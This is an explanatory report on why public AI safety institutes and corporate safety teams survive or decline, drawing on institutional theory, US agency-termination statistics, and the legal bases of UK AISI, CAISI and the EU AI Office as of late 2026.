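# What makes AI safety regulators and company safety teams last

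## What it means for a safety body to last

An AI safety body is an organisation, or a unit inside one, whose staff try to find and reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies have set up a number of these bodies since 2023. Much of their work consists of evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some of the bodies have since changed their names or lost their directors, and a few have closed. In this report, a body lasts if its safety work continues through changes of leader, budget and political or commercial climate, which is harder than just keeping the organisation open.

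A public AI body is a government organisation that tests, oversees or regulates advanced AI. One example is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models built by private companies. Ministers and legislators decide whether it continues. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, an internal safety team, in October 2023 to track dangerous capabilities in its own models. The OpenAI managers who decide whether that team continues also sell the models it examines.

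### Bodies that regulate and bodies that advise

Public AI safety bodies differ in whether they have the power to regulate. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, surveyed seven jurisdictions and identified the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common pattern. All three had technical staff, a remit confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office, launched in early 2024, also evaluates models and has a unit for AI safety, but it regulates the EU's whole AI market under the AI Act.

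The American institute is a small division of the Commerce Department, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until it was renamed again in 2026. It can test companies' models only with their consent. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill that two members of the House introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory and would generally let a company deploy a model only after it had acted on the reviewers' recommendations. The reviewers would work at the National Security Agency, so the bill would not give CAISI the power to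 hold up a model's release.

An institute without powers has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, because otherwise it may not see their models. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, noted the worry that this leads to capture, where the industry comes to steer the body meant to check it. Government status gives the testers some leverage over an unwilling company, though much less than a law would.

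Suppose an evaluator tests a new model three weeks before its launch, finds that it can break into networks that earlier models could not, and advises a two-month delay. If she works at the EU AI Office, the company has to consider the law that her colleagues enforce. If she works at UK AISI or CAISI, the company can reject her advice and launch on time. If she works on the company's own safety team, she is advising her employer, and the executive who reads her memo may also have a sales target to meet.

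### Tools and institutions

Whether people still listen to a safety body in ten years depends partly on whether it has become an institution. The American sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished institutions from mere organisations in *Leadership in Administration* (1957). *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) quotes his description of an organisation as "an expendable tool, a rational instrument engineered to do a job". An organisation becomes an institution when people come to value it beyond its technical task, a change Selznick called institutionalisation. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, his test for this was expendability, meaning whether the people involved would discard the structure once it became less efficient.

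Suppose a contractor offers to run the evaluator's tests at half the price. If her unit is a tool, the manager signs the contract and nobody minds, but if it is an institution, her colleagues, legislators, journalists and perhaps some of the companies object because they think they would lose more than a set of test results. Besharov and Khurana stress that, for Selznick, nearly every organisation had both a technical and an institutional side, and that the two are in tension.

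Boin, Fahy and 't Hart (2021), in *Guardians of Public Value*, turned Selznick's idea into criteria for public organisations. An institution has a distinct identity and the competence to go with it. Its reputation is so strong that people take its existence for granted and can hardly imagine a proposal to abolish it. It stays viable by changing its practices to protect its core. No AI body could meet this standard yet, because the criteria require a long record and the oldest AI bodies date from 2023. The book's twelve cases, which range from the Swedish central bank (1668) to the World Anti-Doping Agency (1999), don't show how likely an organisation is to meet it. Most public organisations perish, many within a decade, but the editors chose ones that had already succeeded, and they acknowledge that this skews the selection.

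Selznick thought that people come to prize an organisation largely because it fulfils personal and group needs. The evaluator's colleagues may defend their unit because they believe in testing, but also because they like the work and the standing it gives them. A minister may defend it because he opened it. Such attachments help a body survive, even if its tests are poor.

### Why anyone heeds the evaluator

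W. Richard Scott, a sociologist at Stanford, offers a way to divide this support into three kinds. He spent a year's fellowship, beginning in 1989, reading theories of institutions from several disciplines. In *My Own Book Review*, he recalls concluding that they disagreed mostly about why people comply with rules and prescriptions. Some theorists thought people comply because it benefits them, others because they feel morally obliged, and others because they suppose any reasonable person would do the same in the situation. Scott called these supports the regulative, normative and cultural-cognitive pillars. A textbook chapter by Scott and Davis, *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, lists what enforces each pillar, and a later table adapted from Scott's work, *Three dimensions of institutionalisation*, adds the emotion associated with each.

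The regulative pillar consists of rules, laws and sanctions. It works by coercion, and people comply out of expedience. The executive who receives the evaluator's memo postpones the launch because a regulator could fine the company, or because company policy gives the safety team a veto and he would lose his job for ignoring it. The emotion involved is fear. When this pillar fails, the executive launches on time and budgets for the penalty, because two months of revenue are worth more than the fine or because nobody has ever levied one.

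Under the normative pillar, people comply because they owe it to others, whose opinion enforces compliance through honour and shame rather than fear. The evaluator writes an unwelcome memo because she thinks an honest tester must, and the executive waits because the engineers he respects would think less of him if he overruled her. Failure is hard to notice because when she changes "delay" to "monitor closely", her colleagues find this sensible and nobody has broken a rule. Scott and Davis give certification and accreditation as the outward signs of a normative system, and AI testing has little of either. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents (systems that carry out tasks step by step without human prompting) act in the real world. Colleagues therefore have no agreed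 standard to cite when an evaluator softens her findings.

The cultural-cognitive pillar consists of assumptions that people act on without weighing them. Everyone in the launch meeting assumes that a model with a bad safety result will not be released, much as airline staff assume that a plane with an open fault report will not take off. People learn such assumptions largely by copying what comparable organisations do, and they feel certain of them. When this pillar fails, people are not defying the evaluator but are confused about what her role is. One person in the meeting takes her memo for a veto, another takes it for a risk estimate, and a third forwards it to the press office.

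Scott and Davis regard rules as the most visible of these supports and the easiest to design and change, but also the most superficial. They regard shared assumptions as the deepest and hardest to change. If they are right, a legislature can pass rules that support a safety body in one session and repeal them in the next, but it cannot create or remove shared assumptions by law. This ranking is a theoretical claim, and it may understate the importance of rules. Boin and colleagues report that legal and structural features fixed when an agency is created seem to raise its chances of survival.

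There is some evidence that outside approval helps organisations survive, and that its value depends on the period. Scott and Davis describe a study of hospitals by Scott and Martin Ruef. While doctors dominated American health care, hospitals endorsed by medical associations were more likely to survive. Later, when managers and markets dominated, endorsements from associations of administrators helped more. Similarly, the respect of academic safety researchers may help an AI body a great deal under one government and little under the next.

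Critics said Scott forced a choice between the pillars. He replied that he had always meant them as tools of analysis, that robust institutions usually combine them, and that the mixture can change, so a system that begins with rules may come to depend on obligation and habit. The scheme fits internal safety teams with one adjustment. Where no outside law applies, a company's managers can rewrite the rules that bind them, so the team depends more on professional conscience and on shared assumptions about how a launch works.

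### Five things that can survive separately

To say that a safety body has survived can mean that it has kept its name, legal basis, staff and budget, power to affect decisions, or safety function. A body can lose any of these while keeping others, as CAISI's recent history shows.

A name is the easiest of them to change. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A new name need not mean decline. The British body, as Araujo and colleagues recount, changed its name from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce to AI Safety Institute between April and November 2023, while the government was putting more money and people into it.

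A safety body's legal basis is the act that creates it and states its tasks, powers and funding. CAISI had no statute of its own for its first two and a half years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law. Its budget has barely changed. Araujo and colleagues put it at $10 million for 2024–25, and the Associated Press later gave the same annual figure, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as acting director.

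CAISI's power to affect decisions is harder to judge. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press that White House officials might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. Others expected that closeness to the president would bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both may be right, since a testing body can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to report what it finds.

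The safety function, which is the reason a safety body exists, is to find out whether a model is dangerous and tell someone who can act on the answer. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its staff may still be testing models and briefing officials in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

A safety body can lose its power and its function while keeping its name, statute and budget, as an invented case shows. A parliament creates a Model Testing Office by statute, with forty staff and an annual grant. For two years, the evaluators receive each new model six weeks before launch, and the minister reads their report before she meets the company. Their findings delay two launches. The next minister wants to avoid a quarrel with the industry, so he lets companies send their models on launch day. He doesn't have to repeal anything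 because the six weeks were a custom and were never in the statute. The evaluators now finish their reports a month after the public has started using a model, too late to affect the launch decision. They keep looking for dangers for a while, out of habit and pride. But the hard tests take months and nobody uses the findings, so easier tests fill the annual report, and the people who cared about the hard ones find other jobs. By the fifth year, the Office has a larger grant and publishes more than ever, but none of its staff are trying to find out whether a model is dangerous.

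Selznick had studied a body that survived in a similar way, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor river basin. The Authority ran its farm programme through local agencies, which won it powerful allies who helped it survive. As Besharov and Khurana retell it, the Authority ended up defending relatively prosperous farmers and opposing conservation policies it had set out to promote, and so lost what Selznick called institutional integrity.

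In a company, the same decline can happen faster and without outsiders knowing, for example when a manager stops inviting the safety team to the launch meeting. Conversely, if the company disbands the team but moves its evaluators into the product group, along with their tests and their say over launches, the safety function survives, at least for as long as their new manager wants it.

### When lasting does harm

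A safety body can also last too long. Boin and colleagues observe that an organisation that does only what its founders built it to do may become redundant once the mission is complete or priorities shift. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a similar concern with the Associated Press, asking what would be left for government testers to do if the largest AI companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators. Government testers are still needed at present, because the companies can limit those evaluators' access and stop using them. If outside evaluators one day had a legal right to examine every model, a government office that repeated their tests would mainly be keeping scarce experts from other work.

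Public esteem can also protect bad conduct. According to Boin and colleagues, people scrutinise a valued institution less than other organisations and forgive its failures for longer. Their example is the FBI, which over its whole history meets Selznick's criteria for an institution. Yet in the later decades under its founding director, J. Edgar Hoover, it engaged in practices that are now widely regarded as questionable or plainly illegal.

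The more likely danger for AI testers is an outdated method. Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier evaluations looked only at the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator will notice only by examining every step. An institute that had trained its staff to check final results, and had built its reputation and its agreements with companies on those checks, would have a lot to lose by admitting that the checks no longer measured safety. A more secure institute could put off admitting this for longer.

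## How often new agencies are abolished, and which survive

Political scientists have measured how often government agencies survive their early years, mostly in the United States, where an official manual lists federal agencies and records which ones have closed. The best-known early study found that very few agencies close, while later studies found that more than half do.

### Two counts that disagree

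To test the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die, Herbert Kaufman compared the organisations inside US federal executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973 (*Are Government Organizations Immortal*, 1976). Only 15% of the 1923 organisations had disappeared, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010).

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

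The main reason for the disagreement is that Kaufman's method misses short-lived agencies. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1945 is on neither of his lists, so he doesn't count its closure. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations created from 1933 to 1936 as part of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, so they opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates. Kaufman's sample was also mostly old organisations that carried out core functions of the state, and he left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis avoided missing short-lived agencies by following agencies from the year they were created.

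The studies also differ in what they count as the termination of an agency. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminates it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. An agency that only gets a new name, or moves whole into a larger agency, counts as surviving. By this rule the US AI Safety Institute survived when it became CAISI, because it stayed where it was in the Commerce Department. Boin and colleagues count any merger or split as a termination, so they would count an AI institute as terminated if a government merged it with a cybersecurity agency, even if all its evaluators kept their jobs.

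### The termination hazard

A loss of 15% over fifty years and a loss of 59% among agencies of very different ages are hard to compare. Researchers therefore use the termination hazard, which is the chance that a body still alive at the start of a year closes during that year. If the hazard in year *t* is *h*ₜ, the chance that a new body is still alive after *n* years is the chance that it gets through every one of them:

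*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

If the hazard is the same every year, this becomes *S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Kaufman found that 85% of the organisations that existed in 1923 were still alive fifty years later. That implies a yearly closure rate of 1 − 0.85^(1/50), or about 0.3%, which is roughly one organisation in 300. Lewis reports that Kaufman's data covered 421 organisations and 27 deaths, a loss of 6%. This is consistent with the 15% loss in the 1923 group if about 180 of the organisations existed in 1923 and the rest came later, because 27 is 15% of 180.

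Suppose that new AI bodies face a much higher chance of closing, 10% a year, and that governments open 100 of them at once. Ten would close in the first year, leaving 90, and nine in the second, leaving 81. After ten years, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would remain.

Lewis's agencies did better than that. His data contain 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency open for one year), an average closure rate of 3.8% a year. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reused the data without temporary agencies and a few others, and its figures give almost the same rate.

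| Study | Organisations | Share that closed | Average yearly hazard | Alive after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In executive departments in 1923, compared with 1973 | 15% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% | 77% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97, followed to 1997 | 59% | 3.8% | 68% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 created 1946–97, followed to 1997 | 57% | 3.6% | 69% |

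The last column is based on a constant hazard, which is clearly wrong for the New Deal organisations. At a constant 2.5% a year, 77% of them would have survived ten years, but only slightly more than half did. Nineteen of the 63 lasted five years or less, and twenty lasted at least fifty. Averaging the hazard over a long period therefore understates the risk in their first decade.

### Whether the first years are the most dangerous

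The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations fail more often than old ones, which he called the "liability of newness". The staff of a new organisation have to learn unfamiliar jobs while working with strangers, and the people they serve are not used to relying on them. The economist Anthony Downs and the political scientist Theodore Lowi similarly argued that a government agency gradually builds ties to legislators and to the groups it serves, so its risk of abolition is highest just after it opens and falls with each year it survives.

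Theories of agency design predict that the risk of abolition is lower in an agency's first years, when the politicians who created it are usually still in office and want to protect it, and grows as they leave.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, based on how politicians learn about an agency. A politician who has just created one doesn't know whether its staff will be competent or follow her wishes, and she finds out mainly from rare events such as scandals or disasters. Because closing the agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, she has reason to wait for more evidence. In their mathematical model, she keeps a running total of the agency's failures relative to what she would expect from an average agency. She closes it when that total crosses a threshold, which is the cost of closing the agency plus a margin for the value of waiting. A new agency may therefore survive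 one early failure but be closed after several within a few years.

The model predicts that the hazard starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then falls. It falls because the agencies with the worst records have already closed, and many of the rest will never cross the threshold.

The American data fit this fairly well. An agency's risk of abolition starts low, though above zero, and peaks when it is about five years old. The risk then declines unevenly, with another rise at 28 years that may be due to chance because few agencies in the data are that old. To check whether the peak simply reflects the time an agency's opponents take to win power, Carpenter and Lewis included changes of governing party in their statistical models. The risk still rose and then fell. They could not rule out that agencies become more expensive to run after a few years, and they did not test whether closures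 actually follow scandals. The evidence for the timing is therefore better than the evidence that learning causes it.

Stinchcombe's idea holds in a weaker form. Federal agencies are more likely to be abolished early in life than later, but the risk is not highest in the first year. An AI institute that has survived three years may therefore still have its riskiest period ahead. UK AISI and its American counterpart both date from 2023, so they will reach the age of highest risk in the American data, about five years, around 2028.

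### What goes with a longer life

In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in any given year as agencies created by executive action. He argues that this is because closing a statutory agency takes an act of the legislature, and because its managers can more easily win support on the committees that authorise and fund it. Agencies with a separate line in the budget, which Lewis used as a sign of size, were not clearly more or less likely to close.

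Changes of government made agencies much more likely to be abolished. The hazard of abolition was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when they were divided, because a divided government is more likely to contain someone who will defend the agency. The hazard rose most when an agency created under one party's full control later faced full control by the other. Lewis puts that increase at 236%, or more than three times the hazard.

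The Office of Technology Assessment shows how this can happen to a technical adviser. Congress created it in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies and proposed laws. Many Republicans resented its staff for moving into areas outside its original charter, such as health care. As Carpenter and Lewis tell it, this did the Office little harm while Democrats controlled Congress. Republicans won control and closed the Office in 1995, saying this would save money.

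Agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was high, even though closures are often blamed on a shortage of money. Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing an agency costs money in the short run, since the government has to pay departing staff, compensate the agency's supporters and find someone else to do the work. If so, a tight budget may protect a small AI institute from closure, though not from cuts.

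In Britain, ministers closed executive agencies (units that run government services at some distance from ministers) partly to make their own mark. In survival data for 1989 to 2012, agencies created by earlier ministers were more likely to be closed, especially if they attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk. This suggests that good work may not protect UK AISI, although a target for processing licences is much easier to check than the quality of a safety test.

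Insulation from the executive also seems to help agencies survive. Boin and colleagues describe Lewis's later finding that agencies were safer if they stood outside existing departments, had heads with fixed terms, and had limits on how many appointees could come from one party. But elected leaders need to be able to direct the government. Lewis (2004) warned in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that if the agencies that persist are also the most immune from presidential direction, presidents may become unable to manage the executive branch.

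Insulation looks less reliable in the New Deal data. Organisations outside the existing bureaucracy were at greater risk at first and became safer only after about five and a half years. Organisations run by a board or commission followed the same pattern, but became safer after about six and a half years. If this holds for AI, a government that sets up an independent AI commission may have to defend it more actively in its first years than it would a unit inside a ministry. Boin and colleagues caution that these organisations were created in unusual conditions and may not be typical.

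Democrats created all of the New Deal organisations, and 83% of the closures took place while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. Some of the organisations had been set up to relieve unemployment and poverty, and had little left to do once the economy recovered.

### Do statutes protect agencies, or do popular agencies get statutes?

Lewis's finding about statutes may reflect political support, because an agency with many powerful supporters is more likely both to get a statute and to last. The finding therefore doesn't show that writing an AI body into law would make it twice as safe from abolition.

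Statutory agencies could close less often than others even if statutes gave no protection, because the agencies that get statutes may already have more support. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies. Fifty have strong support and a 2% chance of being closed each year, and the other fifty have weak support and a 6% chance. The legislature passes statutes for 40 of the strongly supported agencies and 10 of the weakly supported ones. If the statutes have no effect, the average yearly chance of closure is (40 × 2% + 10 × 6%) ÷ 50, or 2.8%, for the statutory agencies and (10 × 2% + 40 × 6%) ÷ 50, or 5.2%, for the rest. A researcher who can't observe support will find, as Lewis did, that statutory agencies close about half as often.

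Lewis accounted for many other influences, including war, unemployment, the party in power and whether an agency was meant to be temporary, but none of them measures how much support an agency had when it was created. The New Deal study comes closer to a fair comparison because all 63 organisations began under the same president, the same party in Congress and the same economic crisis. Those created by law lasted 37 years on average, and the others lasted 23. Once Boin and colleagues accounted for the organisations' type of work and other features, creation by law had no statistically significant effect on how long they lasted.

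We would expect this if selection explained the difference, but the evidence is weak because only 25 of the organisations were created by law, and a real effect could easily go undetected in a group this small.

Stronger evidence that statutes help comes from agencies that live through both divided and unified government. The same agency is more likely to be abolished under unified government, and its initial popularity can't explain that later change. This suggests that agencies are harder to close when more people have to agree, and a statute adds to that number. A statute probably helps, but less than Lewis estimates. A bill to establish CAISI in law, such as the one that a House committee advanced in June 2026, would therefore offer some protection, but it would also be a sign that the center already had support in Congress.

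### Applying the record to AI bodies

AI bodies are too few and too young for anyone to estimate their yearly risk of closure with much confidence. If ten public AI bodies had each existed for three years and none had closed, that would be 30 body-years without a closure. Even if the true risk were 9.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no closures in that time. The record would therefore be compatible with all ten bodies surviving their first decade, or with only about four doing so.

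The American institute was founded under a Democratic president and has stayed open, though under another name, under a Republican president and a Republican Congress since January 2025. Both are associated with a higher risk of abolition in Lewis's results. But this is only one case, and even a body with a 15% chance of being abolished each year has a 72% chance of surviving for two years.

The older studies may also cover organisations too unlike AI safety bodies. Lewis left out research institutions, purely advisory bodies, and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. UK AISI and CAISI mainly do research and give advice, and CAISI is very small. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), a study of British agencies, notes that statistical research on the causes of closure has relied on American data. In a parliamentary system the government normally controls the legislature, so agencies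 may get almost none of the advantage that American agencies get from divided government.

A more basic problem is that these studies measure whether an organisation exists, not whether its work continues. Lewis points out that when the US government closes an agency, it usually gives the functions to another one. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining work. The data count the commission as abolished, even though much of its work continued. Carpenter and Lewis also did not count agencies as abolished if they stayed open after budget cuts had made them ineffective, because they thought such cases were rare and usually ended in formal closure anyway. An AI institute that kept its staff but no longer received models before launch would therefore still count as a survivor.

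There seem to be no comparable data for units inside companies, which don't publish a list of the teams they open and close. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations*, compared whole organisations across sectors and was surprised to find the highest mortality in the US federal government. But she calculated annual mortality by dividing the share of organisations that died by the number of calendar years each study covered. If a study covers a century and every firm lasts five years, this method gives a rate of 1% a year, when the real rate is about 20%.

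Of more than 25,000 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, about half disappeared from the market within a decade. That is a risk of nearly 7% a year, and it was roughly the same at every age. An internal safety team probably faces a higher risk than its company does, because it can close when the company fails or when a manager reorganises a healthy company. However, a team may survive the takeover of its company if the buyer keeps it.

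## The legal basis of a public AI body and what it takes to undo it

Statutes seem to protect agencies by increasing the number of people who must agree to close them. Who must agree depends on the body's legal basis. A single cabinet secretary can close some AI bodies. Closing others requires the agreement of both chambers of a legislature and a president, although recent American cases show that a determined president can stop most of an agency's work without the legislature.

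### Five legal forms

The weakest legal basis is a minister's announcement. The minister decides to create a unit, finds staff and money within her department, and tells the press. She or her successor can close the unit in the same way at any time. The British and American AI safety institutes both began like this.

An executive order is a written instruction from a president to the executive branch. It can give tasks to several departments at once, and a department head can't override it. But that president or a later one can revoke it by signing another order, without notice or a vote.

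Budget language is a line in a spending law, or in the committee report that goes with it, that sets aside money for a named body. Legislators write it, so it shows that the body has some support outside the executive. It usually lasts for one fiscal year, and a committee report does not bind the department as the law itself does. If a spending law gives a testing centre "at least $10 million", the department must spend that much on it, but if the law says "up to $10 million", the department may spend less.

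A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it. In the United States, repeal takes a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the 100-member Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. In Britain, a government with a parliamentary majority can often pass a short repealing act within months.

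An independent commission is a statutory body run by several members with fixed terms. American law traditionally let the president dismiss such members only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. An opponent of the commission therefore had to repeal the statute or wait for the members' terms to end. In June 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of this protection against dismissal.

| Legal form | Who can reverse it | How | Shortest time |
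|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's announcement | The minister or a successor | A new decision | A day |
| Executive order | The president or a successor | A new order | A day |
| Budget language | The legislature | Leaving the line out of the next spending law | Up to a year |
| Statute | The legislature and, in the US, the president | A repealing act | Months, often years |
| Independent commission | As for a statute, but the US president can now replace most commissioners alone | A repealing act, or letters of dismissal | Months or years for the body, a day for its members |

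This ranking covers how hard a body is to close, not how likely anyone is to try. A body with a weak legal basis can outlast one with a stronger basis if nobody in power wants to close the weaker one.

### The American institute without a statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and it assigned work on AI testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Two days later, the department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of this work. The institute's legal basis was the department's own decision, not the order.

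President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, and the reporting requirement ended with it. The institute stayed open because revoking the order did not cancel the department's decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and rewrote its mission in June 2025, again without needing a vote in Congress.

Observers disagree about whether this counts as survival. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites the institute as proof that AI bodies housed in government are politically fragile, because the government "dismantled and repurposed" it in less than two years. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that the institute and its successor had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish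 CAISI*. Obernolte seems closer to right about the work in 2025, since the center kept evaluating models and published a study of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September. But Wallsten is right that the institute was fragile, because Lutnick could have closed it as easily as he renamed it.

Congress has since given the center some recognition through the budget, appropriating up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. A Republican Congress funded a body that a Democratic administration had founded, but the $10 million was a ceiling, and Congress has to renew the funding every year.

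A president can also change the terms agencies use, but not the wording of statutes. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. If Congress had already put CAISI's name into law, the administration would have needed an act of Congress to change it.

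### The bill to codify CAISI

Codification means writing into statute a body that has existed by executive decision. Members of Congress have been trying to codify the American institute since 2024, when a Senate committee approved by voice vote a bill that never became law. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a new version on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

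In the House, Obernolte supported codifying the center, arguing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supported codification, but he wanted the center to focus more narrowly on technical standards, which he considered NIST's real strength, while Obernolte emphasised evaluating models. A statute that satisfies both could allow a future director to neglect the evaluations.

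On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. As a single bill, it might have had to go through eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. Obernolte introduced the one for CAISI, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

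The version the House Science Committee (2026) prepared for that vote would add a section to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The new section would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, lists the center's tasks as measuring what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, evaluating advanced systems, and developing voluntary standards and tests. The center would have 180 days to define which systems count as "covered frontier systems".

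The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The six-year total would be $120 million, compared with $300 million over three years in the June draft. Obernolte called the lower figure insufficient. He offered amendments to restore $100 million a year and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money, but not in a way that might "undermine future progress on the bill".

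Codification would also be temporary, because the section that establishes the center would expire five years after enactment, according to PolicyRisk. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the center would lose its statutory basis in December 2031, about two months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. The Commerce Department could presumably keep the center open after that, but only on its own authority, as it does now.

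No CAISI bill had become law by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The bill tracker in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows no action after the committee's approval in June. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

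They will then face a different Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the government will be divided from January. In Lewis's data, the risk of abolition was about half as high under divided government. CAISI may benefit less, because divided government protects an agency mainly by requiring Congress to agree to close it, and CAISI can be closed without Congress's agreement.

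### A task force with 120 days

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its three vice chairs also have full-time jobs running the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the federal personnel office.

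The group has 120 days to report to the president, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects, which include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. Under its reported charter, the group is also meant to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, though it can only recommend such a duty.

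Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. This is true, but a temporary group can have a lasting effect if someone with more authority adopts its advice. Obernolte's plan to codify CAISI built on the recommendations of a House task force he had helped lead in the previous Congress. Unlike Clayton's group, that task force was made up of legislators, who could introduce the bill themselves. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends a reporting law, the president can ignore the recommendation, and if he agrees with it, he will still have to persuade a Democratic Congress to pass the law.

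### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office rests on two legal acts, one much easier to undo than the other. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024 and placed it inside its department for digital policy. The Commission could reorganise or dissolve the Office by another decision. The AI Act, which the EU adopted later in 2024, gives the Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires it to entrust this work to the Office. To remove these tasks, the Commission would have to propose an amendment and win the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of the EU's national governments.

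This can happen fairly quickly when they agree. The AI Act took about three years to pass. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of its deadlines, as Wallsten mentions, and the resulting amendment took effect eight months later, in July 2026.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have its own staff or outside experts test a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American federal body has comparable powers over advanced AI models.

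But the Office is not an independent agency. It has no board or legal personality, and the Commission as a whole decides on fines. Suppose an evaluator at the Office finds that a new American model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and recommends that the Commission restrict it. Her recommendation goes through the department to politically appointed commissioners, who are also responsible for trade with the United States. They may decide against a restriction because the timing is bad for a dispute, and the Office can't overrule them.

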